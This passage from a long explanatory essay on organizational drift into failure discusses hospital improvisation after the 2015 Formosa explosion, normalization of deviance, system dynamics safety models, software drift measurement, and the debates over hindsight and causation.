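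In another pattern, units work at cross-purposes, each solving its own problem in a way that makes things harder for others. In a hospital that has "gone solid," in Cook and Rasmussen's phrase, staff do this when they hide free beds from other units. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, examines how such local strategies interact in a hospital. Preventing this pattern takes coordination across units and levels of management.

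The third pattern is holding to methods that no longer fit. Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, when an organization under production pressure discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its limits. Organizations can guard against this by revising plans before a failure forces them to. Some companies that run large computer systems welcome small failures, even during busy periods, because these reveal how the system behaves at its limits. This approach is much easier to use with a website than with a reactor. At these companies, staff review each failure without assigning blame. The next failure will probably be different, so the aim is partly to practise diagnosis and coordination.

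### Four hospitals after the Formosa explosion

On 27 June 2015 a cloud of coloured cornstarch exploded at a water park in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and injured 499 people. Their burns covered 44% of the body on average. Within six hours they had reached 36 hospitals, several of which had prepared for far fewer patients. Fifteen people (3%) died, which emergency medicine specialists considered remarkably few for burns this severe.

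In *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the night at four of the hospitals from patient records and 34 interviews. The bed counts below leave out a few resuscitation beds.

| Hospital | Emergency beds | Patients before the burn victims arrived | Peak number of patients | Hours over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial | 28 | 43 | 88 | 5 |
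| Taipei | 20 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
| Wan Fang | 26 | 26 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Shuang Ho | 34 | 27 | 35 | 0.5 |

Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists, and its only plastic surgeon was away. It had never handled an incident with more than 15 patients, and that night it received 30. But a vice president saw an early news report and called in the emergency and surgical managers before the official alert. The director of surgery took charge, nurses learned burn care on the spot, and staff got more supplies from partner hospitals before running out.

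Mackay Memorial, the closest of the four to the park, had much less warning. Its first burn patients arrived 35 minutes after the explosion, when its emergency department was already overfull. Doctors put breathing tubes into 20 people. Staff opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so that patients with lighter injuries could rinse their own burns. Patients, off-duty staff and outsiders crowded the department, which recovered only after a manager reorganized the space, about 50 minutes after the first wave. A young doctor from another department realized the burn ointment would run out and ordered more from suppliers directly.

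Chuang and colleagues identified 19 kinds of adaptation and found that most came from individual initiative and adjustments to normal protocols, not from a practised disaster plan. The adaptations also had drawbacks. Staff bypassed the usual stock controls, including those for controlled drugs, and put off paperwork. All four hospitals ended up with duplicate or missing patient identities. Wan Fang cleared its lobby for a busload of people with mild burns. Fewer patients came than expected, some of them with severe burns, and staff later moved the lobby patients back.

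The case is good evidence that improvised changes kept emergency departments working when plans fell short, but weaker evidence that they saved lives. The victims were young, averaging 23 years old, their survival depended on long treatment afterwards, and the researchers had no comparison group of hospitals that had kept strictly to their plans. The overload was also short. Chuang and colleagues warn that a longer crisis might have worn out the staff and driven some away, so the same adaptations could have failed in the second week.

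### Violations that people come to tolerate

A workaround adopted on a difficult night can continue after conditions improve. In 2006 René Amalberti and colleagues adapted Rasmussen's model to explain how this happens. At first, people depart slightly from the rules to save time or get through a busy shift. Managers benefit from the extra output and say nothing, and the departures spread until they become the ordinary way of working. Vincent and Amalberti call this the "illegal normal". Further pressure can push people into what Amalberti's group called the forbidden space, where practice clearly violates normal limits and a small additional lapse can easily harm someone.

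In Amalberti's version, unlike Rasmussen's, migration can stop. Departures from the rules can stay at a tolerated level for years, and they can shrink if the pressure eases. His group therefore recommended managing violations instead of trying to eliminate them, for example by relaxing rules that don't suit the work and encouraging colleagues to restrain one another.

The forbidden space can also become permanent. English and Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, describe hospitals in poorer countries where severe shortages of staff and equipment never end. They call the improvisation there an "everyday crisis", though outsiders sometimes admire it as everyday resilience. In one of their examples, a hospital has run out of screened blood, and a junior doctor must decide whether to give unscreened blood to a child with life-threatening anaemia from malaria. Giving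 it may well be the best choice for that child, but it is also a sign that the hospital has no reserve left and the system is failing.

Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, ask how necessary workarounds escalate into risky violations. They suggest, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that staff may take visible disorder as a sign that nobody enforces the rules, so that one departure encourages others. Their support for this comes mostly from outside hospitals, such as a study in which academics littered more when their shared kitchen was already untidy.

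### Judging a workaround before the outcome

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a workaround or which workarounds are safe. In the review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, fewer than 30% of the studies defined the term, and some definitions described a benefit to patients while others described unsafe behaviour.

In a hypothetical example, nurses on two newborn wards normally check each baby every three hours. On a busy night, nurses on both wards check the stable babies every six hours. On the first ward, the senior nurse approves the change for babies who meet written criteria, records it, and ends it when the rush is over. On the second, nurses skip every other round whenever they are short of staff and record the missed checks as done. An observer who counted checks that night would find no difference. English and Vincent would rate the second ward as more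 degraded, because its workarounds are improvised instead of planned and staff may skip checks on seriously ill babies too.

Four questions can help separate such cases before anyone knows the outcome. Can people outside the immediate team see the change? Can they undo it? Does anyone review it against evidence? Does the change restore or consume reserve, the spare capacity the system would need for the next disturbance? The table applies these questions to cases from earlier sections and to one of Mackay Memorial's adaptations.

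| Change | Visible? | Reversible? | Reviewed? | Effect on reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial treats lighter burns in spare rooms | Yes | Yes, within hours | Afterwards | Frees beds but uses staff time |
| NASA flies with eroded O-rings | To engineers, less so to senior officials | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Consumes it |
| Helicopters enter the Iraqi zone before the fighters | To radar controllers | Yes | No | Consumes it |
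| Alaska Airlines lengthens its greasing interval | To the regulator | Yes | Yes, on unclear evidence | Consumes it |
| Hypothetical airline does the same with longer-lasting grease | To the regulator | Yes | Yes | Leaves it unchanged |

Visibility and reversibility barely distinguish the harmful changes from the others. Neither does review, since NASA repeatedly reviewed its O-rings against a baseline that kept moving. Only the effect on reserve separates the cases correctly. This is a lenient test, however, because anyone filling in the table already knows how the real cases ended. A fairer test would have assessors rate many workarounds without knowing the outcomes, then compare their ratings with what happened later.

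Reserve is also harder to judge than it looks in the table, because a good adaptation often uses some of it up. Suppose a ward's staff can work 40 extra hours before exhaustion, each surge of patients takes 30 of those hours, and staff recover 10 hours a week. If surges come every three weeks, the staff recover fully each time. If they come every two weeks, the reserve is 40 hours before the first surge, 30 before the second and 20 before the third, 10 fewer than the surge requires. The staff do the same thing in every surge. Whether it keeps the ward running or exhausts the staff depends on how soon the next surge comes, so nobody can tell by studying one surge alone.

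People can also replenish one reserve by drawing on another. Mackay Memorial relieved its emergency department partly by transferring patients, which used up beds at other hospitals. This was sensible when 36 hospitals were sharing the load, but if every hospital transferred patients at once, they would compete for the same beds. An assessor therefore has to count the whole network's reserve as well as that of the unit making the change.

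The other three questions are still useful because they affect whether anyone will notice that the reserve is shrinking and be able to act. However, staff cannot report a workaround they no longer recognize. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, relied on pharmacists' own reports and acknowledges that some may break rules unknowingly by following local custom. Visibility can even do harm, because colleagues who see a departure to which nobody with authority responds may take the silence as permission.

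A change may also become harder to reverse than it looks. The chemical plant can advertise for a second night operator at any time, but the person who left may have been the only one who understood the heating loop. Managers can test this by occasionally returning to the original arrangement to see whether it still works. Reviews should be scheduled in advance and compare current practice with the assumptions behind the original design. On the first newborn ward, this would mean checking each month how many nights nurses had used the six-hour interval. If the number rose from two nights a month to twenty, the ward would be short of staff even if every baby had done well.

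Punishing every departure would make these questions harder to answer, because staff would hide their workarounds. A busy ward does not have time to ask all four about every shortcut, so it makes more sense to ask them about workarounds that recur or weaken a safeguard, such as the checks on the newborn babies.

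## Simulating and measuring drift

The four questions about a workaround depend on somebody's judgement, and a person who has spent years in a drifting organization may be a poor judge of it. A calculation or an instrument might do better, but Rasmussen's diagram is not enough to build either one. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the diagram doesn't specify which variables to record, how to measure movement or where the boundaries lie. Researchers can fill these gaps with assumptions when they simulate an organization, but anyone monitoring a real one needs something they can count.

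### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s, is a common way to simulate drift. It draws on control engineering. In *System Dynamics*, Sterman (2002) recommends it for studying policy resistance, a system's tendency to respond to well-meant interventions in ways that defeat them. Rasmussen's group had met this problem when people adapted to the group's safety improvements.

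The method describes a system in terms of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them. Suppose that 20 valve tests fall due each month at the hypothetical chemical plant and the crew completes 18. The backlog of overdue tests is a stock, the tests falling due are its inflow, and the completed tests are its outflow. A manager who watches only the completion rate sees a steady 90%, even though the backlog grows by 24 tests in a year.

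A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flows. Suppose untested valves tend to break down, and every ten overdue tests lead to enough repair work to make the crew miss one more test a month. The backlog then reaches about 43 tests after one year and 177 after two. Without the feedback, it would be 48 after two years. By the end of the second year, repairs take up nearly all the time the crew had for testing. Modellers call a loop that amplifies change, like this one, a positive loop. A negative, or balancing, loop pushes a stock toward a target, as when a manager pays for overtime whenever the backlog grows.

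Balancing loops can settle short of their targets. *Thinking in Systems* (2015) gives the example of a room with a thermostat set at 18 °C. The furnace adds heat, but heat leaks out through the walls, so the temperature levels off slightly below 18 °C. Safety standards can likewise settle below their target when a safety department keeps restoring them while production pressure keeps wearing them down.

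### Simulated organizations

*Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* found seven safety simulations in a database search that it does not claim was comprehensive. One of them, by Cooke, reconstructs the 1992 disaster at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia and shows how production pressure fed back into the mine's operation and undermined safety. A more general one, by Rudolph and Repenning, suggests that disasters depend more on how many unresolved interruptions have piled up than on how severe any one of them is.

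*Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) reviews several of these models and adds another. In the new model, the rate of incidents depends on how good the rules are and how closely people follow them. When incidents become frequent, people feel threatened and follow the rules more closely, which brings the rate down again. Lyneis and Madnick made this balancing loop weak because people tend to discount harm that is rare or delayed. The loop works best when incidents are common, so it offers little protection to an organization after a long run of safe years.

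The simulations confirm the danger of relying on what organizational theorists call single-loop learning, in which managers respond to an incident by enforcing the existing rules more strictly without asking why people had been breaking them. The model also includes the time that safety tasks take, which many accounts of safety culture leave out. If a manager insists on every valve test but provides no extra hours, the crew still lacks the time to do them.

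The simulation closest to Rasmussen's diagram is a system dynamics model by Morrison and Wears, which Krasnovsky cites as an earlier study inspired by Rasmussen. Pressure to improve performance causes the simulated organization's boundary of acceptable performance to drift. In various scenarios, the model reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described, including operation so close to the margin that the risk of catastrophe was very high. Further experiments suggested some ways to make the organization safer.

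Simulating the theory is a useful check because writing the equations can reveal gaps that are easy to miss in words. The simulation shows that the factors Rasmussen described are sufficient to produce drift, but not that real organizations contain them in the same proportions, since the modellers built them in.

### The confidence trap

*When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* describes a model that includes both a plant's operator and its regulator. The model has 43 parameters and five balancing loops. Failures are common early in the plant's life but become rare as engineers learn from them. The regulator then comes to trust the operator and agrees to relax measures that would limit the harm from a disaster. Meanwhile, the operator gives up some safety for productivity. The industry also stops revising its safety standards, which gradually become outdated as equipment,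 materials and uses change.

The model's equation for the operator's drift is:

drift rate = (productivity gap × operator's safety level) / drift delay

The productivity gap is the shortfall from the productivity target, as a fraction of that target. The drift delay sets how quickly the operator acts on it. At the same time, the operator's safety level moves toward the industry standard, at a rate equal to the difference between them divided by an adjustment delay. If the gap and the standard stay constant, the two movements cancel out when:

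operator's safety level = industry standard / (1 + productivity gap × adjustment delay / drift delay)

Suppose the gap is 20%, the adjustment delay is 24 months and the drift delay is 12 months. (These values, like those below, are illustrative and do not come from the model's documentation.) The operator's safety level settles at about 71% of the standard. Halving either the gap or the adjustment delay would raise it to 83%. Under these equations, steady production pressure lowers the operator's safety level by only a limited amount unless the standard also falls.

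The model rates safety on a scale where 1 is perfect, and calculates danger as 1 minus the product of the operator's safety level and the standard. With a perfect standard, the operator's safety level settles at 0.71 and the danger is 0.29. If the standard decays to 0.8, the operator's level settles at 0.57 and the danger rises to 0.54. A disaster occurs when the danger exceeds the plant's capacity to prevent one. If that capacity is 0.8 under a strict regulator and 0.4 under a trusting one, a danger of 0.54 leads to a disaster only under the trusting regulator.

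| | Strict regulator (capacity 0.8) | Trusting regulator (capacity 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date standard (danger 0.29) | No disaster | No disaster |
| Outdated standard (danger 0.54) | No disaster | Disaster |

Neither change alone causes a disaster. A regulator would be right to conclude that the plant can tolerate relaxed demands while the standard is up to date, and an industry body would be right to conclude the same about postponing a revision while the regulator is strict.

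The drift equation is the model's weak point. Drift, which the documentation describes as a natural tendency, is built in as a premise, so a simulated disaster is not evidence that the tendency exists. The equation also makes drift fastest when productivity is furthest below target. This is plausible for a struggling company that cuts corners, but it also means that a plant with constant breakdowns loses safety faster than one that runs smoothly. Cook and Rasmussen blamed long quiet periods for the loss of safety. In this model, those periods act through the regulator's trust and the frozen standards rather than through the drift equation.

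Another modeller could have written a different equation, and it would be hard to tell which was right, because nobody can measure trust or an operator's overall safety level with an instrument. The modellers vary the parameters systematically to find which policies most affect whether disasters occur. This is a good way to choose what to investigate in a real industry, but it doesn't estimate how often disasters will happen there. Helferich and Chatzimichailidou (2016), in *Modeling The Drift To Unsafe State*, call system dynamics models "illustrative, not predictive", and planned to interview experts to get better values for their own model.

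### Measuring movement in software

Software is a convenient place to look for drift because it can record much of what it does. Krasnovsky built a runtime observer, a program that tracks how a running system moves relative to limits its engineers have declared.

The main example concerns retries. When one part of a system asks another for data and the request fails, it can try again. The retry may succeed, but it adds work, and engineers therefore set a limit on retries. If they allow more of them after each local success, the system may gradually become overloaded. Krasnovsky defines the retry fraction as the share of all attempts that are retries, and the margin as the limit minus this fraction. It follows that:

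change in margin = change in limit − change in retry fraction

In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, requests for catalogue data reached the same state, with 100 initial attempts and 20 retries. Retries made up 16.67% of the 120 attempts, so under a limit of 50% both runs had a margin of 33.33 percentage points. But the retry fraction had just fallen to this level in one run and had just risen to it in the other. A dashboard that displayed only the current margin would have shown no difference between them.

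Krasnovsky then cut the limit to 20% for the run with the rising fraction. The margin shrank to 3.33 points although the system's behavior had not changed. In the formula, the whole loss comes from the lower limit.

The same separation is more important when a limit moves outward. Suppose a team raises its accepted limit on retries from 50% to 60% while actual retries increase from 40% to 45%. The margin grows from 10 points to 15, even though the system is doing more repeated work and may be closer to failing. Anyone who measures margin only against the accepted limit can miss drift, because that limit can move faster than the operating point.

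The observer also calculates how much further the system would have to move in its latest direction to reach a limit. For every 100 initial attempts, the 50% limit allows 100 retries and the 20% limit allows 25. The run already had 20. The calculation uses natural logarithms to measure proportional change, which gives ln(100/20) = 1.609 for the 50% limit and ln(25/20) = 0.223 for the 20% limit. The observer tracks four counts: the initial attempts and retries for two kinds of request. In this run only the catalogue retries were changing relative to the other three counts, so in the geometry Krasnovsky uses, both values are multiplied by the square root of 3/4, or 0.866. The distance to first contact is therefore 1.394 under the old 50% limit and 0.193 under the new 20% limit.

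Cutting the limit removed nine tenths of the margin in percentage points and about 86% of the distance on the logarithmic scale. Both measures are legitimate, so the remaining margin has no single value even when every count is exact. Neither measure shows how soon the system will reach the limit. The system might reach it in a minute or turn back before getting there.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

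Drift is also hard to measure because software changes while it is being monitored. If engineers split a component in two, the original component's count may fall by half even though the system is doing the same work. Krasnovsky's observer relies on engineers to declare which new components replace which old ones, and adds up the counts accordingly.

The test consisted of eight runs of a demonstration application, each with 19 ten-second windows. Krasnovsky introduced faults by script, raised the number of attempts allowed per request from two to three, and split, merged and replaced components. The extra attempt allowed 667 requests to succeed after failing twice. Three versions of the observer each had 362 assessments to make. The version that kept the original list of components could make only 129 of them, got 80 completely right, and was wrong 48 times about whether the system was within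 its limit. The two versions with updated lists made 304 assessments, all correct, and withheld the rest.

The two updated versions did equally well, although one used simple retry fractions and the other used the full logarithmic geometry. The improvement came from keeping track of what was being counted. Similarly, counting Alaska Airlines' A checks between jackscrew greasings would have shown no change from 1988 to 1994, even though the interval in flight hours grew by 60%.

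### Detecting a gradual shift

The geometry may matter more for noticing slow changes. In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually moved processor time between the 11 components of a system and compared each of 250 runs with its own control, in which the allocation stayed fixed. The detector kept a running average of departures from normal, weighted toward recent measurements, and raised an alarm when the combined departure became too large. One version used each component's share of processor time, and the other used logarithms of ratios between shares.

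Both versions detected the shift in all 250 cases. The logarithmic version was earlier in 207, tied in 40 and later in 3, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. One possible reason is that a component going from 1% to 2% of processor time has doubled its use. That is a large change on a logarithmic scale, but in raw shares it is the same size as a move from 40% to 41%.

Some of this lead may come from a more sensitive alarm, since the logarithmic version also raised false alarms in more of the control runs (9, compared with 6). When Krasnovsky made the logarithmic version's threshold 10% stricter, both versions raised false alarms in 6 runs, and the lead fell to about 39 seconds. But Krasnovsky chose the stricter threshold afterward, using the same control runs, so the two versions may not be equally reliable on new data. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the logarithms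 from that of other parts of the detector.

More importantly, the 50 seconds are how far the alarm came ahead of another detector's, not how far it came ahead of a failure. Nothing failed in this experiment, and nobody acted on the alarms. Earlier warning may also bring little benefit. Krasnovsky cites a 2026 trial of another system, DriftGuard-SLA, in which earlier interventions came with only an inconclusive reduction in the time the service spent missing its performance targets.

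### Leading indicators

Most organizations cannot count their work as completely as a computer can, and many have tracked safety by counting accidents and injuries. These counts are lagging indicators, which change only after something has gone wrong, while leading indicators are meant to change beforehand. According to *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, it has long been accepted that accident and injury counts can't capture the true state of an evolving system.

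The engineer Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, has proposed looking for leading indicators in the assumptions behind a system's safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from her work the lesson that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that organizations can prevent it by design or detect it with such indicators. Every safety analysis makes assumptions about how and where people will use the system, and *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* explains that safety controls may become inadequate when those assumptions stop being true. An organization can therefore write the assumptions down and check them regularly.

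*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies a similar idea to a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In its example, an automated system guides aircraft on a runway. On clear, dry days, staff might let aircraft stray slightly further from the intended line so that each spends less time on the runway. More aircraft can then use it and nothing goes wrong, so nobody sees the change as a violation. But the system no longer matches the claims in its safety case, and staff may loosen the limits further. Comparing current settings with those claims would reveal the difference before an accident did.

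The accidents described earlier each involved an assumption that somebody could have monitored.

| Assumption | Possible indicator | What was known before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas never damages the shuttle's O-rings | Flights with damaged rings | Damage on 14 of 24 flights |
| A ferry is ready for sea unless someone reports a problem | Sailings with the doors open | At least five in the company's fleet |
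| Fighters search the Iraqi zone before other aircraft enter | Days on which helicopters enter first | Helicopters did so routinely |
| Grease keeps jackscrew wear near 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours | Wear rate of each nut | Airlines did not have to record it |

In the first three cases, people inside the organization already had the information. NASA's engineers in effect had a leading indicator and explained away its readings. An indicator is more likely to help if the organization decides in advance which reading will stop operations, because it is harder to reinterpret a result after agreeing what it would mean. The table also relies on hindsight, since it lists only assumptions that failed. An engineer designing the shuttle would have had to choose from a very long list of assumptions.

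The wear of flight 261's jackscrew nut was an indicator that had to be checked often enough to give warning if the grease failed. Two readings taken three days apart differed by 0.007 inch, which gives a rough idea of the measurement error. At the expected rate, the nut would have taken 7,000 flight hours to wear by that amount, so frequent checks might have seemed pointless. But the nut wore so much faster that a check after 1,000 hours would have shown about 0.012 inch of new wear, nearly 8,000 flight hours before the crash.

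Good indicators are hard to find for less mechanical work. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* suggests this may be because interactions in complex systems obscure how risks arise. It reports a proposal to combine accident counts with indicators drawn from incident analysis and from the variability of normal work.

### The accident boundary and organizational pressure

Krasnovsky's retry limits are accepted limits, and the study did not establish the point at which retries would cause the service to fail. Krasnovsky proposes relating such limits to exhausted resources and failed services as a next step. Software engineers can do this fairly easily by overloading a copy of the system until it breaks, but hospitals and chemical plants have no copy to test this way.

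The alternative, inferring the danger from a record of safe operation, requires a very long record. If accidents occur independently and none has happened in *n* operations, the record rules out, at 95% confidence, an accident rate above about 3/*n*. NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights could rule out only a failure rate above roughly 12% per flight. To support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights. The calculation also assumes that the last flight was as safe as the first. If the organization was drifting, its early successes are weak evidence of its current position, and leaving them out makes the record even shorter.

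Organizational pressure is also missing from Krasnovsky's measurements. The observer can detect that a team raised its retry limit, but not whether the team had new evidence or a deadline. Questionnaires can partly fill this gap. Lyneis and Madnick cite research, beginning with a 1980 study by Zohar, that asks employees how they perceive safety at work. Some of it links safety to work pressure and to managers' commitment. But people who have come to see tight schedules as normal in engineering, as Vaughan found at NASA, may not report them as pressure. Decisions may be easier to study than perceptions. If an organization recorded who asked for each change to a limit and why, before anyone knew the outcome, it could at least count how often cost or schedule was the reason.

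## Whether drift explains accidents

Saying that drift explains an accident means claiming that the safety margin had eroded, that the accident would not have happened without the erosion, and that people could have recognized the erosion at the time. Without a record of who changed each limit and why, an investigator has to work backward from the accident and may end up calling whatever happened before it "drift".

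### Evidence that a margin eroded

The claim that a safety margin eroded needs evidence from at least two dates to show that the margin was once wider. Alaska Airlines' maintenance records show such a change, but much of the evidence about the Zeebrugge ferry does not. Drift cannot explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, because its flaw was there from the start.

Investigators also tend to look for erosion only in organizations that have had an accident. This selection on the outcome is misleading because almost any organization departs from its rules if someone looks closely enough. Rasmussen thought this was true even of nuclear operators.

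*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) calls accidents the most interesting and least useful things that safety researchers study. Researchers can rarely observe an accident directly, so they rely on material that investigators have already filtered and interpreted. They also can't find out what was unusual about an accident by studying only that accident.

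Some safety writers stress that serious accidents often follow long periods without one. Theories with and without drift both predict this pattern. For example, if a plant never changes and has accidents at random, on average once in 50 years, about 82% of them will follow at least ten years without an accident.

### A warning sign that safe organizations share

The more common erosion is in organizations that stay safe, the less it helps predict accidents. In a hypothetical industry of 10,000 organizations, 100 (1%) will have an accident. Erosion is present in 90 of those 100 and in 5,940 (60%) of the other 9,900. An eroding organization therefore has a 90 in 6,030 chance of an accident, or about 1.5%, compared with 1% for the industry as a whole.

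The table shows what happens if erosion is more or less common among the safe organizations.

| Safe organizations that show erosion | Chance of an accident with erosion | Chance of an accident without erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

In every row, 90 of the 100 accidents involve erosion, so an investigator who studies only the accidents can't tell which row describes the industry.

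In the middle row, erosion is a poor warning sign, because only one in 67 eroding organizations is heading for an accident. But eroding organizations are about six times as likely to have an accident as the rest. If erosion causes the whole difference, preventing it would avoid about 75 of the 100 accidents. Drift could therefore cause most accidents in an industry and still be nearly useless for predicting which organization will fail next.

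### A review of 33 studies

Little published research was designed to show how common erosion is where nothing goes wrong, though it might still do so. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) collected work that applied Vaughan's concept to dangerous industries. In February 2021 they searched four databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and similar phrases, and found 147 separate items. They discarded items that were off the subject, too vague or solely about the space shuttle, along with 20 whose full text they could not get. Of the 33 they kept, 14 concerned healthcare, nine energy and process industries, and ten other work such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

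The first author coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven components arranged in a cycle. The cycle follows Vaughan's account but adds risk normalization, a growing tolerance of a familiar danger, as a step before departures from procedure. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures can all contribute to the cycle, and a prompt response to near misses can interrupt it. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalization came up in eight of the nine energy and process papers but only three of the healthcare papers.

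These figures are counts of papers, so they do not show how many hospitals or refineries have the problem. Sedlar and colleagues report that 21 of the 33 studies used secondary data and seven others were case studies. They did not grade the studies' quality, because they thought the usual criteria did not suit conceptual papers and case studies. They describe their own model as preliminary and untested. The search terms also favour papers that support the concept, because a researcher who concluded that normalization played no part in an accident might never use the phrase.

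Studies of this kind can show that writers in many industries recognize the same pattern, and can suggest how its parts are related, but they can't show how often the pattern occurs or how much it adds to the risk of an accident.

A few of the 33 did look at ordinary work. Naweed, Rainbird and Dance observed and interviewed train drivers, and reported that they had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains run faster. On some journeys, drivers routinely travelled under caution signals the whole way. This is better evidence of a shift in practice than an accident report, though it doesn't include a collision rate. Bogard and colleagues, also in the review, state that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious process safety problems. If so, many safe organizations must show erosion, and the industry is closer to the lower rows of the table than the top one.

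### What it means for drift to cause an accident

An investigator can sometimes establish the cause of a single accident without a comparison group. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, distinguishes three meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause makes the outcome inevitable if nothing else changes, as when the first domino in a row falls. A necessary cause is one without which the accident would not have happened. A statistical cause raises the risk across a population, as smoking does for lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it.

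Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, uses these distinctions to defend the Swiss cheese model against Leveson's charge that it reinvents Heinrich's dominoes. He answers that in Reason's model the failure of one barrier does not normally cause the next to fail, so each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. The model's history may have encouraged the confusion. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, show that it developed in several steps over about ten years, and Hopkins notes that the best-known drawing omits the organizational sources of the holes.

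Dekker questioned whether analysing accidents in retrospect is valid at all, since the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators only need to find something that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident, and that this does not require predicting the future.

Hopkins's essay criticizes how Leveson and Dekker read Reason and does not discuss whether organizations drift. Its argument still helps the theory of drift, because Dekker's objection would also defeat Dekker's own account of flight 261, which is a retrospective analysis. The argument also makes the theory look less novel, since Reason had already described latent failures that could lie dormant for years.

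Even for flight 261, whose records are unusually good, it is hard to show that the accident would not have happened without the erosion of safety margins. A shorter greasing interval would have saved the aircraft only if mechanics had done at least one of the extra greasings properly. They probably would have, but this is not certain, because investigators had doubts about the last greasing.

A necessary cause may also be unimportant. Every accident has countless necessary causes, including the fact that the victims came to work that day, and Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that somebody could control. That is a sensible way to choose remedies, but it doesn't show that a remedy will work elsewhere. Hopkins had argued earlier, in *Issues in safety science*, that recommendations for prevention need evidence from beyond the particular accident. The claim that organizations in general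 drift into failure is statistical, so it needs such evidence too.

### Hindsight and what people could have known

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias bears most directly on the claim that people could have recognized drift at the time. Grøtan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, calls practical drift and normalization of deviance "powerful metaphors" for understanding a failure afterward, but very difficult to spot as they happen. Grøtan cites Le Coze's argument that without an accident to guide them, people who study an organization have fuzzier clues to follow, and sometimes none.

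Hopkins accepts that hindsight distorts judgements of blame, especially in court, but considers it "a virtue, not a vice" when the purpose is prevention, because it reveals things that the people involved did not know. He is right about remedies. A shipping company can fit door lights after a ferry capsizes without deciding whether anyone should have foreseen the accident. But whether people could have recognized the danger depends on what they knew at the time, and knowing the outcome distorts judgements about that, as it does in a negligence case.

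Documents written before an accident are better evidence, since their writers did not know what would happen, but investigators still choose which ones to quote. Suppose a shipping company receives 200 written warnings a year, and one describes the fault that later sinks a ship. Investigators will probably quote that warning, but to show that managers should have acted on it, they would have to explain how it differed from the other 199 when it arrived. The Zeebrugge captains' request for door lights meets this standard fairly well, because company ships had already sailed with open doors several times and the lights were cheap.

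The shuttle's records show how drift can look like improvement. Dillon and colleagues, whose work Sedlar and colleagues summarize, found that anomaly reports declined over the missions before both shuttle disasters. They suggest that people had stopped treating some anomalies as worth reporting. A manager who watched only the number of reports could have concluded that engineers were solving the problems.

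How often the O-rings eroded was a better measure. Engineers noted erosion on nine of the last ten flights before *Challenger* was lost, compared with five of the 14 flights before those. The insulating foam that led to the loss of *Columbia* had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA downgraded the problem only months before the disaster. In both cases people could have recognized that a fault kept recurring, but it is less clear that they could have known how close it had brought them to losing a shuttle.

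### The critics and the replies

*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticizes what its supporters call the "new view" of safety, which includes Hollnagel's Safety-II, Dekker's related Safety Differently, and the American movement Human and Organizational Performance. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of them reduces accidents or injuries. By Cooper's account, a review of 472 works on resilience engineering reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance, and a review of 46 works on safety management found no quantitative studies of whether the approach helps.

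Cooper asks for studies of more than 30 companies over several years, before and after they adopt the new view, with matched companies that do not adopt it. The demand is reasonable, but Cooper's own main contrast falls well short of it. Cooper says the two philosophies can be seen most clearly in deep-sea fishing, where captains decide alone and fatal accident rates halve under formal safety structures. This contrast does not test Hollnagel's or Dekker's methods, because the captains are simply continuing to fish in bad weather.

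Cooper's criticism does not refute drift either. The new view recommends ways to manage safety, whereas drift is an explanation of what goes wrong, and it can be correct even if nobody has found a remedy. Some people who accept this explanation reject the new view. Leveson (2020), for example, complains in *Safety III* that the traditional practice Hollnagel describes bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

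Defenders reply that traditional safety work has mostly examined accidents, which lie at one end of the range of outcomes, and that Safety-II corrects this (*What Safety-II Isn't*). This is a good answer to the problem of selecting cases by outcome, provided researchers also record which organizations later have accidents. The paper also argues that Safety-II rests on decades of research and so is not a fad, but this does not answer Cooper's objection, which is about results.

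*The power of case studies in system safety* (2020) defends case studies and praises Hopkins's reconstructions of the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, and of the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout. The *Deepwater Horizon* reconstruction identifies faults at every level from operators to corporate policy. A good case study can show how a decision at head office affected the people on a drilling rig, which a comparison of accident rates could not. It can also suggest what a larger comparison should measure.

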